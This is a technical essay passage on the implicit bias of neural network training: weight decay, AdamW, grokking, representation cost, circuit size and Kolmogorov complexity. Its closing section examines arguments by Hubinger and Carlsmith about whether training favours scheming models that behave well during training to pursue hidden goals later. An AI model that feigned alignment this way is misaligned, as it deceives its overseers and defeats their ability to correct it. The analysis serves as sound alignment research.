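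A learning rate that rises as the loss falls gets there much faster, because the t in these formulas is the sum of the learning rates. In Lyu and Li's digit experiment with such a schedule, log(1/ℒ) grew roughly in proportion to the number of epochs, so twice as many epochs would about halve the fraction. But practical training stops at far higher losses than that run did.

### Why language models don't meet the starting condition

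A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Lyu and Li's theorem applies once the loss, summed over every prediction in the training data, is below log 2 ≈ 0.69. On a trillion tokens, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 99% would still have a summed loss of about 10 billion.

Often no weights can meet the condition. Suppose one training document begins with "The" and another with "In". The model has to predict both words from the same empty context, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the two losses add up to at least log 4, twice the threshold. The same happens wherever identical contexts have different continuations. The minimum-norm problem then has no solution, because each word would need a higher score than the other.

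Long passages rarely occur twice, so a large enough model could in principle memorise how each one continues. That would take many passes through the data, but developers usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. On the first pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so its average loss can't fall below the real uncertainty about the next word. A single word with two equally likely continuations adds at least 0.69 to the total loss on average, which is enough to reach the limit.

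Many passes over a small set of questions with fixed answers could bring the loss below the threshold. But the theorem also requires a homogeneous network, and standard transformers aren't homogeneous, so it gives no reason to expect training to favor small weights in language models. Weight decay is a more obvious reason to expect that.

### Weight decay as a penalty

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

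θ ← θ − η∇ℒ(θ) − ηλθ

For gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. At the global minimum, this amounts to penalizing the representation cost.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum tends to its largest possible value. The result covers homogeneous networks of any depth and width, and norms other than the Euclidean one, provided that some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly.

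A two-layer network that gives every example the same score shows why. Let its normalised margin be γ. At squared length s = ‖θ‖², the average exponential loss plus the penalty is

e^(−γs) + (λ/2)s.

The best length gives a score of γs = log(2γ/λ), and the penalised loss is then

(λ/2γ)(1 + log(2γ/λ)).

For λ = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.00055 if γ = 1 and 0.00029 if γ = 2, so the direction with the larger margin gives the lower value. The penalty is log(2γ/λ) times as large as the remaining loss, about ten times in the first case. As λ shrinks, the loss becomes a smaller share of the total, and the comparison depends more on how large the weights must be in each direction. But the dependence on λ is only logarithmic. Reducing λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only doubles the score at the minimum, so the approach to the largest margin can be slow here too.

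Wei and colleagues also constructed data on which the penalty helps. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the other, and the rest are random noise. A network with four neurons can separate the classes by computing |x₁| − |x₂|. The global minimum of the penalised loss predicts well with a number of training examples proportional to d, but the kernel method that corresponds to lazy training needs a number proportional to d².

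In an experiment on other artificial data, Wei and colleagues started a two-layer network from large weights and trained it on 200 examples, with and without a weak penalty. The training error reached zero within 50 steps. Over 20,000 steps, the network with the penalty moved further from its starting weights and ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy.

### Still only a stationary point

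Wei and colleagues' margin theorem describes the global minimum, but gradient descent can stop wherever the penalised gradient vanishes. For the summed exponential loss, that condition is

θ = Σᵢ (e^(−qᵢ)/λ) ∇qᵢ(θ),

where qᵢ is the score of example i. This is the stationarity condition of the minimum-norm problem, with multipliers e^(−qᵢ)/λ. A small penalty therefore leaves training with the same candidates as before, including the bad ones.

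In the two-neuron counterexample of Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, weight decay shrinks the inactive second neuron's weight vector but can't change its direction, so training with a small penalty still ends at the one-neuron network.

*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) gives a more general description of the stationary points that SGD finds. They are global minima of a smaller convex problem that includes only some of the possible activation patterns. In the two-neuron example, the smaller problem lacks the patterns that the best solution needs, in which a neuron is active on just one input.

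Wei and colleagues prove that training reaches the global minimum in one setting, a two-layer network with infinitely many neurons and a differentiable activation. At every step they replace a tiny fraction of the neurons with random new ones. If a direction would lower the penalised loss, some neuron is therefore always close to it, and that neuron grows exponentially. Reaching the minimum takes time polynomial in the dimension and the desired accuracy. They leave networks of finite width to future work.

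For small two-layer ReLU networks, the convex reformulation gives the true minimum of the penalised loss, so we can check how close training comes.

- In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), 4 of 10 SGD runs on an artificial classification problem ended at stationary points above the minimum.
- *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that SGD often got stuck on five one-dimensional examples when the network had few neurons, and that the gap closed as the width grew. On 2,393 examples of heart recordings, SGD with 50 neurons also missed the minimum.
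- *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) is more optimistic. It describes SGD and Adam as finding nearly global minima "extremely well", and proves that, under assumptions on the inputs, a random sample of the activation patterns is enough to come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

These comparisons use the sum of the loss and the penalty. A run with a higher total could have a larger norm, a worse fit or both, so the comparisons measure the excess norm only indirectly.

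### What AdamW penalises

With Adam, weight decay and a squared penalty are no longer the same. If we add the penalty to the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √v along with everything else. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, keeps the two apart ("decoupled" weight decay):

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ

We can work out what this penalises by asking where the weights stop moving. Suppose each step uses the whole training set. At a fixed point the gradient gᵢ of each weight is constant, so m = gᵢ and √v = |gᵢ|, and the two terms cancel when

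gᵢ/(|gᵢ| + ε) = −λθᵢ.

The left-hand side is always smaller than 1 in size, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Solving for gᵢ shows that the fixed points are the stationary points of

ℒ(θ) + ε Σᵢ [(1/λ) log(1/(1 − λ|θᵢ|)) − |θᵢ|].

For weights far below 1/λ, the added term is approximately (ελ/2)‖θ‖², a Euclidean penalty whose coefficient is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the default ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1. Near 1/λ, the term grows without limit. As ε goes to zero, AdamW minimizes the loss over networks whose largest weight is at most 1/λ in absolute value. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, the same norm that describes Adam without weight decay.

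With small random batches, the average v also contains the random variation of the gradient. If its standard deviation sᵢ is much larger than the average gradient, the weights balance when gᵢ ≈ −λsᵢθᵢ. This is the condition for a squared penalty that has a separate strength for each weight and is strongest where the gradient is noisiest. The noise changes as the weights do, so the penalty isn't a fixed function of the weights. Results about an explicit penalty on ‖θ‖² therefore don't carry over to a typical AdamW run.

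### Grokking

In some tasks, a network fits its training data early, predicts new data no better than chance for a long time, and then suddenly predicts nearly all of it correctly. Power and colleagues discovered this behaviour, called grokking, in small arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, where the network has to predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Grokking suits the hypothesis well because the network moves from a perfect fit that generalises badly to one that generalises well, and weight decay seems to drive the change.

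In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced grokking in a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons. With p = 97, they trained on 40% of the 9,409 pairs, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. Larger starting weights delayed the jump, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, until the decay was so strong that the network could no longer fit the training data.

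Their explanation is that training has one bias early on and another later. Suppose the weights start at α times a fixed vector, with α large and the outputs at zero. Weight decay shrinks this starting part to αe^(−λt). While it is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so training is lazy and the network behaves like a kernel method. The starting part shrinks to its fixed unit size at

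t = (log α)/λ,

and from then on the direction of the weights has to change substantially.

Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch is sharp. For any small c > 0 and large enough α, the network is still close to the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ, but is close to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem by time (1 + c)(log α)/λ. They assume that λ shrinks like a power of 1/α and that the network is homogeneous with an output that is smooth in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

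The theorem also covers regression, where the constraints are that the network fits every label exactly. Without a penalty, the solution that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Weight decay removes the effect of their size, and training again reaches a KKT point, although which one can still depend on the starting weights.

The same change of bias can also make predictions worse while lowering representation cost. Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal linear networks, in which the early solution has the largest ℓ₂ margin and the late one should have the largest ℓ₁ margin, and so the lowest representation cost. In one task, only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label. Up to constants, the ℓ₂ solution needs about 300,000 examples to learn this task and the ℓ₁ solution about 100. With 256 examples, the network grokked. In a second task, the true rule had a large ℓ₂ margin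 but not necessarily a large ℓ₁ margin. Test accuracy was 100% at first, then fell to nearly 50% after long training, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

For matrix completion, the proven result is stronger than convergence to a KKT point. If the true matrix has low rank and enough of its entries are known, gradient flow with weight decay, starting from a slightly perturbed multiple of the identity, reaches a global minimum and approximately recovers the matrix. In one experiment, 95% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table were hidden. The network fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its error on the hidden ones dropped only after about a million steps.

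They also repeated the modular addition experiment without weight decay, using a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Test accuracy still rose from about 0% to 100%, but gradually, between t = 10¹⁰⁰ and t = 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The implicit bias alone led to a solution that generalises, but on a time scale that no run with an ordinary learning rate could reach.

### Does the falling norm cause the jump?

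In runs with weight decay, the norm usually falls before test accuracy rises. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fall is necessary. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition with p = 59, using AdamW with λ = 1. In ordinary runs, test accuracy passed 90% when the norm had fallen to about 55. In other runs, once the network had fitted its training data, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table shows the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 runs.

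| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every one of these norms, so the norm doesn't have to fall to a particular value. But each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubles the delay. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, a norm of 71 at the lower learning rate would have seemed to prevent generalisation. Rescaling the weights once and then training without constraining the norm changed the delay by only about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

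Other work points to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that networks generalise quickly and consistently when training regularly rescales the weights to their original norm, and that the learning rate has a stronger effect than weight decay. But the relative size of the updates can't be the main factor in the table's results. A norm of 71 with a learning rate of 0.008 allows relative steps about five times as large as a norm of 46.4 with a rate of 0.001, yet generalisation takes eleven times as long. Lazy training may be part of the reason, since larger weights need a smaller change of direction to fit the data.

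Khanh and colleagues found that the effect depends on the architecture. In a small attention network without normalisation layers, holding the norm 15% above its usual value instead of 15% below it increased the delay from 718 to 73,966 steps. With normalisation layers, which make the output insensitive to the size of many weights, holding one group of weights at a high norm no more than doubled the delay.

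Grokking can even occur while the norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for modular addition and subtraction, using Adam without weight decay, and concludes that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Khanh and colleagues cite similar results on images and film reviews. They also cite work by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties favouring sparsity or low rank produced grokking while the Euclidean norm often grew.

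These results refute the claim that a falling norm is necessary, but not the hypothesis about representation cost. With the logistic loss and no weight decay, the theory predicts that the norm grows and the normalised margin improves. Fixing the norm doesn't remove the preference for a large margin, because at a large fixed norm the direction with the lowest loss is close to the one with the largest normalised margin. A test of the hypothesis would have to track that margin, or the representation cost, through the jump.

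The network's internal representations may provide a better signal of the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a representation. In a control experiment with matched norms, this entropy fell before the network generalised, and growth of the norm did not explain it. This behaviour is closer to a preference for low rank than to a preference for small weights.

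### How close does training come on modular addition?

For modular addition, we know the largest possible margin exactly, though in a different norm. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied two-layer networks with the activation z². They measured size by the L₂,₃ norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' Euclidean lengths and takes the cube root. If the training set contains all p² pairs and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest normalised margin is

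√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

For p = 71 this is about 0.00046, so the smallest norm at which a network can give every pair a margin of 1 is about 12.9. In every network that achieves this, each neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency, and the neurons together use all the frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a small penalty on the same norm. The networks approached this maximum, and each neuron had a single frequency. The same happened for parities of 4 out of 10 bits and for the composition of permutations of five objects, each with a suitable activation and norm. So on these tasks, training with a penalty comes close to the global minimum, not just to some KKT point.

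The choice of norm affects what this result implies about ‖θ‖². In these networks a neuron's output grows with the cube of the norm of its weights. Splitting one neuron into k identical smaller ones leaves the L₂,₃ norm unchanged, but multiplies the neuron's contribution to ‖θ‖² by k^(1/3). Minimising the Euclidean norm therefore favours fewer neurons and could give a different network. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with the ordinary Euclidean penalty, most neurons had about 90% of their power in one frequency. Their proof doesn't cover that case, so it doesn't give a minimum norm to compare with the trained network's.

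## Does a low cost mean a simple program?

The last step of the hypothesis is that a low representation cost makes a function simple in a way that helps on new data. Researchers use "simple" for at least five properties: small weights, few linear pieces, low rank, a small circuit and a short program. Some of these imply others, but most of the proved implications hold in only one direction or only for an unusual kind of network.

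### Five kinds of simplicity

Small weights don't imply few linear pieces, or the reverse, even for functions of one input. The function 1000σ(x) has two pieces and a representation cost R₂ of 1,000, while a function whose slope rises from 0 to 1 in a thousand equal steps has 1,001 pieces and a cost of 1. For very deep networks, Jacot's limit theorem relates the cost per layer to the function's rank, but a function of rank 1 can still fit any finite training set exactly.

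A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that works on bits. Every small circuit has a short description. Each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two other gates, so there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, and T log₂(3T²) bits are enough to specify one. For 1,000 gates that is about 21,500 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so a function with a small circuit has a low K(f).

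A short program does not always have a low cost, because it can run for a very long time. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation fits on a few pages, but a circuit that carries out the same search needs separate gates for every step. Jacot expects the smallest circuit that fits the data to predict worse than the shortest program mainly on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds its length.

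### How circuit size grows with accuracy

In his work on deep learning as a "convex paradigm of computation", which he revised in March 2026, Jacot connects circuits to the weights of a network. A circuit can only approximate a real-valued function. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of gates that computes f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε, with inputs and outputs written in binary. Jacot classifies functions by the rate γ in

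C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

Halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ, which is 4 for γ = 2 and 262,144 for γ = 18. The value of γ also affects how much data is needed for learning. Jacot proves that if a function with a bounded c fits N examples, its squared error on new data is at most about N^(−2/(2+γ)). For γ = 18, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many examples. He estimates a γ of about 18 for language models because their measured loss falls very slowly with more data. The comparison is loose because the formula is an upper bound for squared error and language models use a different loss.

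The obvious circuit for the average of m functions that all satisfy the bound with c = 1 runs m circuits side by side, so it needs m times as many gates as a circuit for one function. For γ > 2, Jacot found a smaller circuit using a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo.

Each function can be written as a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections, where the kth correction has a size of about 2^(−k) and takes about 2^(γk) gates. The new circuit averages each correction over a random sample of the m functions. The finest corrections are about as small as the permitted error, so a few sampled functions are enough. Coarser corrections are larger and need more sampled functions, but they take fewer gates per function.

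For γ = 4, each level needs 8 times as many samples as the next finer level, but each sample has a sixteenth of the cost, so the level's total cost is half as large. The cost of all the levels together is therefore about twice that of the finest one, however many functions there are. Random samples achieve the required error on average, so at least one fixed choice of samples achieves it. The final circuit uses that choice and contains no randomness.

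The calculation works for every γ > 2. For smaller γ, the coarse levels use the most gates, because sampling alone takes about ε^(−2) gates. Jacot therefore calls γ > 2 the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime. In this regime, the set of functions with a given circuit cost is convex up to a constant factor. This factor doesn't depend on the number of functions, but in his proof it grows without limit as γ approaches 2. By contrast, Ongie and Parhi showed that depth destroys the convexity of the Euclidean representation cost.

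### A measure of weights that tracks circuit size

Gradient descent can't adjust gates, so Jacot turns to residual networks, whose layers have skip connections. Suppose we delete most of the weights at random and enlarge the ones that remain, so that every weight keeps its average value. Deleting a weight does little harm if the weight is small or if the output hardly depends on it. By a linear approximation, if we choose the deletion probabilities accordingly, about R_lin(θ)²/ε² weights are enough for an error of ε, where

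R_lin(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f_θ/∂θᵢ‖

and ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the inputs.

To get a rigorous result, Jacot replaces R_lin with a more complicated quantity, R(θ), which is at least half as large as R_lin and is different from the representation cost R(f). Like R_lin, R(θ) is an ℓ₁ norm with a separate factor for each weight. In R(θ), that factor is the largest signal that can reach the weight, times a bound on how strongly a change at that point can affect the output.

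He then proves a bound in each direction, here without logarithmic factors:

- **From weights to gates.** A circuit with about R(θ)²/ε² gates approximates the network to within ε, whatever its width and depth.
- **From gates to weights.** If f needs ε^(−γ) gates, some residual network approximates it to within ε with R(θ) of about ε^(1−γ). The construction replaces AND by a minimum, OR by a maximum and NOT by a change of sign, and adds up one such network for each level of accuracy.

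If γ = 3 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore the constants, the circuit has 1,000 gates and the residual network has R(θ) = 100. Turning the network back into a circuit gives (100/0.1)² = 1,000,000 gates, the square of the original number. Minimising R(θ) therefore gives a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible.

The construction from gates to weights also measures the worst error instead of the average one, penalizes deep circuits more, and requires f to be continuous in a quantitative sense. A circuit can compute a step function with only one comparison, but a network with a small R(θ) can't reproduce the jump. For functions composed of smooth steps, the gap between the two directions is narrower. If each step has 12 inputs and three derivatives, for example, the best rate is 12/3 = 4, and Jacot guarantees 15/3 = 5 instead of 8.

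A guarantee that only limits a circuit's size to the square of the smallest possible can be too loose to rule out memorisation. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, a lookup table that recognises every positive example needs at most about 100,000 gates. If the smallest circuit that fits the data has 400 gates, the guarantee allows up to 160,000.

Jacot's theorem also differs from actual training in that R(θ) is not the Euclidean norm that appears in weight decay and in the theorems about homogeneous networks. For a chain of ten weights with product s, R_lin is proportional to |s|, while the smallest squared norm is proportional to |s|^(1/5). Doubling s therefore doubles R_lin but raises the smallest squared norm by about 15%.

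Training follows R_lin more closely in one case, diagonal linear networks whose inputs all have the same typical size. For these networks, the smallest R_lin is proportional to Σ|βᵢ| at every depth. Woodworth and colleagues report that gradient flow from vanishing weights minimises this sum in regression, even where a different solution has a lower Euclidean cost.

The other gap is that nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises R(θ), which is hard to differentiate. R_lin is differentiable and convex as a function of f, but it lacks R(θ)'s rigorous two-sided bound. In future work, Jacot aims to find a differentiable measure with such a bound and use it to prove convergence. His early work suggests that barriers between solutions disappear in very large networks, which would leave the escape from saddle points as the main difficulty. Each escape may correspond to learning one more sub-circuit.

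### The minimum circuit size problem

The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given the complete truth table of a function on n bits and a number s, whether a circuit with at most s gates can compute the function. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) shows that a proposed circuit can be checked by counting its gates and running it on all 2ⁿ inputs.

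Finding the circuit is much harder. The count (3T²)^T gives about 6 × 10²⁴ possible circuits with ten gates, and no known algorithm does much better than trying them all. Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of NP-completeness, tried and failed to prove that this problem is as hard as any in NP. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) describes the question as open, as did Jacot in March 2026.

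The training data contain only some rows of the truth table. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) cites a proof that finding the smallest circuit that fits such a partial table is NP-hard. The paper itself studies circuits without NOT gates, for which even approximating the smallest size is hard if certain NP problems take exponential time. So, as with minimising the norm, we shouldn't expect gradient descent to find the smallest circuit for every dataset.

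Jacot's convexity result suggests that a dataset might be easier if its best circuit is a sum of small ones, because a learner could look for them one at a time. For ten circuits of five gates each, the count gives 2.4 billion candidates for each circuit, but about 10¹⁹⁴ for all 50 gates together.

### Weight norm and description length

For looped networks, small weights do mean a short program. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run for as many steps as the task requires with a fixed set of weights. Musat (2026) proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that if the weights have constant precision, the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute f grows like K(f)/log K(f).

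The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Choosing one of a million possible positions encodes about 20 bits, so the network can store a program in the pattern of its non-zero weights. Conversely, a list of those weights and their positions describes the whole network. Constant precision is essential because it gives every non-zero weight a minimum size, so the norm reflects how many there are. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5000137 barely changes the norm, so without this restriction a single weight could store an arbitrarily long program in its later digits.

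Musat concludes that the global optimum of training with a well-chosen weight decay compresses the data about as well as Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)). This closely links norm and simplicity for these networks. But because no algorithm can compute K(f) in general, no training method that stops after a predictable time can reach this optimum on every problem.

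In a network without loops, the kind of simplicity that small weights produce depends on the architecture. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that take bits as inputs and have first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron computes an AND of some inputs or their negations, and the output neuron computes an OR of the results. For example, the network σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) computes the formula

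(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁),

which is true if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Logicians call this shape disjunctive normal form. The formula mentions variables four times, so its length is 4, and the first layer has four non-zero weights, so its squared norm is also 4. Mingard proved that for every Boolean function, the smallest squared norm of the first layer equals the length of the shortest such formula, if the formula may have a NOT in front.

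A function can have a short program but no short formula of this shape. The shortest such formula for the parity of seven bits has length 7 × 2⁶ = 448, but a circuit can compute the same parity with 24 gates, and a program needs only a short loop.

### When the lowest norm gives the wrong answer

Mingard trained these networks on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Ordinary SGD doesn't work with discrete weights, so he used a random search that favours changes that lower the error and, with weight decay, the norm. When the labels were the parity of four of the bits, weight decay greatly improved the predictions on the remaining inputs. The network could reach 100% accuracy, with weights that encoded exactly the shortest formula. Weight decay no longer helped for parities of five or more bits, and for the parity of all seven, accuracy on new inputs fell as the number of training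 examples grew.

A two-bit example explains how more data can hurt. Suppose the learner sees three of the four rows of "exactly one bit is 1":

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | not shown |

Only two functions fit these rows, "x₁ OR x₂" with length 2 and the true rule with length 4. The lowest-norm fit is therefore "x₁ OR x₂", which predicts 1 for the last row, where the correct label is 0. The lowest-norm fit gets the missing row wrong whichever row is left out. The same is true with 127 of the 128 rows of the seven-bit parity, because leaving out one clause shortens the formula from 448 to 441.

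So a low norm helps when the true rule has a low norm in the architecture we use, and can do harm when it doesn't. Mingard's setting is small and artificial, and he lists the discrete weights and the lack of ordinary SGD among its limitations. But a better optimiser wouldn't help in the parity example, because the problem is defined so that the lowest-norm fit is wrong.

### A preference that exists before training

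Networks can also favour simple functions without minimising anything. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proved that a single threshold neuron with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that several common architectures with random weights tend to compute low-frequency functions, so gradient descent can't be the only cause of this bias.

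*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard and his co-authors, also reports experiments that varied the strength of the networks' preference for simple functions to see how it affects generalisation. The experiments used ten-layer tanh networks on functions of seven bits, and measured a function's simplicity by how well its table of outputs compresses. Increasing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference. After training on 64 inputs, the networks with larger starting weights made many more errors on the other 64 when the true function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was complex.

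Even with the larger weights, a random network was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex ones were still more likely in total.

In ReLU networks, the scale of the random weights made almost no difference. Scale can't matter in a ReLU network without biases, because the network is homogeneous, so the preference there must come from the share of weight directions that compute each function. The minimum-norm problem depends on only the single best direction for each function. A function computed by a large share of directions therefore need not have a low minimum norm, or the reverse.

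### Deep learning as a search for programs

The program-synthesis hypothesis goes further than any of these results. Under this hypothesis, deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. The best evidence comes from studies of how trained networks work internally. Researchers found that the weights of a small transformer trained on modular addition place the numbers on circles and add them with trigonometric identities. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to dog heads gets its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object.

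Norm-based theory explains part of the first example, since a theorem by Morwani and colleagues predicts similar periodic weights in two-layer networks. No comparable theorem covers the image classifier.

We can't infer from examples like these how common such mechanisms are, because researchers report the ones they can interpret. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also think that networks learn algorithms, but they expect these algorithms to often resemble "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". And finding an interpretable algorithm in a network doesn't show that training produced it because it was short.

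The hypothesis also doesn't explain how gradient descent would find a short program. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length, and changing one bit can change a program's behaviour completely. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, and nobody has explained how that leads to short programs. It doesn't always do so, since parity has a very short program that gradient methods with noise can't find in a reasonable time.

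Jacot's picture of learning one sub-circuit after another is a possible answer for some tasks. Each sub-circuit would have to reduce the loss before the network has learned the later ones. He notes that earlier results on learning in stages seem to require the intermediate steps to correlate with the final output in this way.

### Simplicity and scheming

Some AI safety arguments about "schemers", or deceptively aligned models, rest on the claim that training favours simple models. Schemers behave well during training only because this helps them pursue other goals later. A schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave identically on all the training data, and which one results would then depend on the biases of training.

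In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered whether training has high path dependence, where runs can end at very different models depending on what each learns first, or low path dependence, where they all converge to essentially the same simple solution. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, citing grokking and experiments by Mingard and others in which SGD found a given function about as often as random sampling of the weights did.

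For that case, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the model's algorithm. He divides the model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. A schemer and an aligned model need the same knowledge and much the same procedure. But the aligned model's code must specify the intended goal, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. Schemers need extra reasoning each time they run, so a preference for fast algorithms would make them less likely. He doubts that this preference is strong enough, because the smallest networks that fit their data tend to generalise badly.

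In terms of the four claims that make up the hypothesis about representation cost, this argument needs versions of the last three:

- Training must reach a global minimum of complexity from almost any start.
- It must do so with practical architectures and optimisers.
- The complexity in question must be code length.

The theorems about weight norm don't provide any of these for large language models. The general theorem guarantees only a KKT point, and in the counterexamples that point depends on the starting weights, which is a form of path dependence. With Adam at a constant learning rate, even the norm can depend on how the training run unfolds. Musat's theorem connects norm to code length, but only for the global optimum of looped networks with constant precision.

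None of this refutes Hubinger, who doesn't derive his claim from weight norms and says that the biases of machine learning are poorly understood. He also has a separate argument for high path dependence, which doesn't depend on reaching a global minimum or on a preference for short code. In this argument, the model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. Once it understands how training works, a small change that turns one of these substitutes into a long-term goal immediately improves its performance, because the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Results on networks that learn in stages show that the order of learning can matter, but those networks are small and have nothing like goals.

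In *Simplicity arguments*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the length of an algorithm when rewritten as code from the number of parameters the network uses for it. To him, the most convincing reason to expect a preference for simplicity is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to improve performance in other ways. This argument requires parameters to be scarce, whereas the theorems about implicit bias assume that the network has more than enough. It doesn't depend on a low norm or a global minimum.

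Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer would save. Any capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty, so a schemer would save only on the parameters needed to point to one concept instead of another. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. A schemer's extra reasoning might also take up parameters. He concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

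Carlsmith also points out that if training selected strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path it took, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to the training data. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, and he doubts that it would.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how the preference for simplicity works. The approximate guarantees for norms allow the result to exceed the minimum by a constant factor or more, so they are too loose to separate two models that differ by one part in 20 billion. But if training picks each model with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), as Solomonoff's prior would, only the difference in bits matters, and 50 bits make the simpler model about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Hubinger's argument uses a rule of this kind, which Carlsmith declines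 to assume. Mingard's experiments with random networks give some support to such an exponential preference, but they tested functions of seven bits, not goals inside large models.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a way in which a preference for simplicity could cause problems even when the data specify the intended behaviour exactly. They use the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low when a solution lies in a broad region of weights with nearly the same loss. Bayesian inference with n examples prefers a simple solution to a more accurate one roughly as long as

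n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

If the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the simpler solution is favored up to about 9,100 examples. A shortcut that follows most of the intended rules could therefore be favored over the full set of rules until there are enough examples.

The theorem behind this formula is about Bayesian inference, and its extension to SGD is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in support of the hypothesis, in which transformers trained on small regression problems first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a more complex one. The simpler solution generalised, while the later one memorised the training problems.
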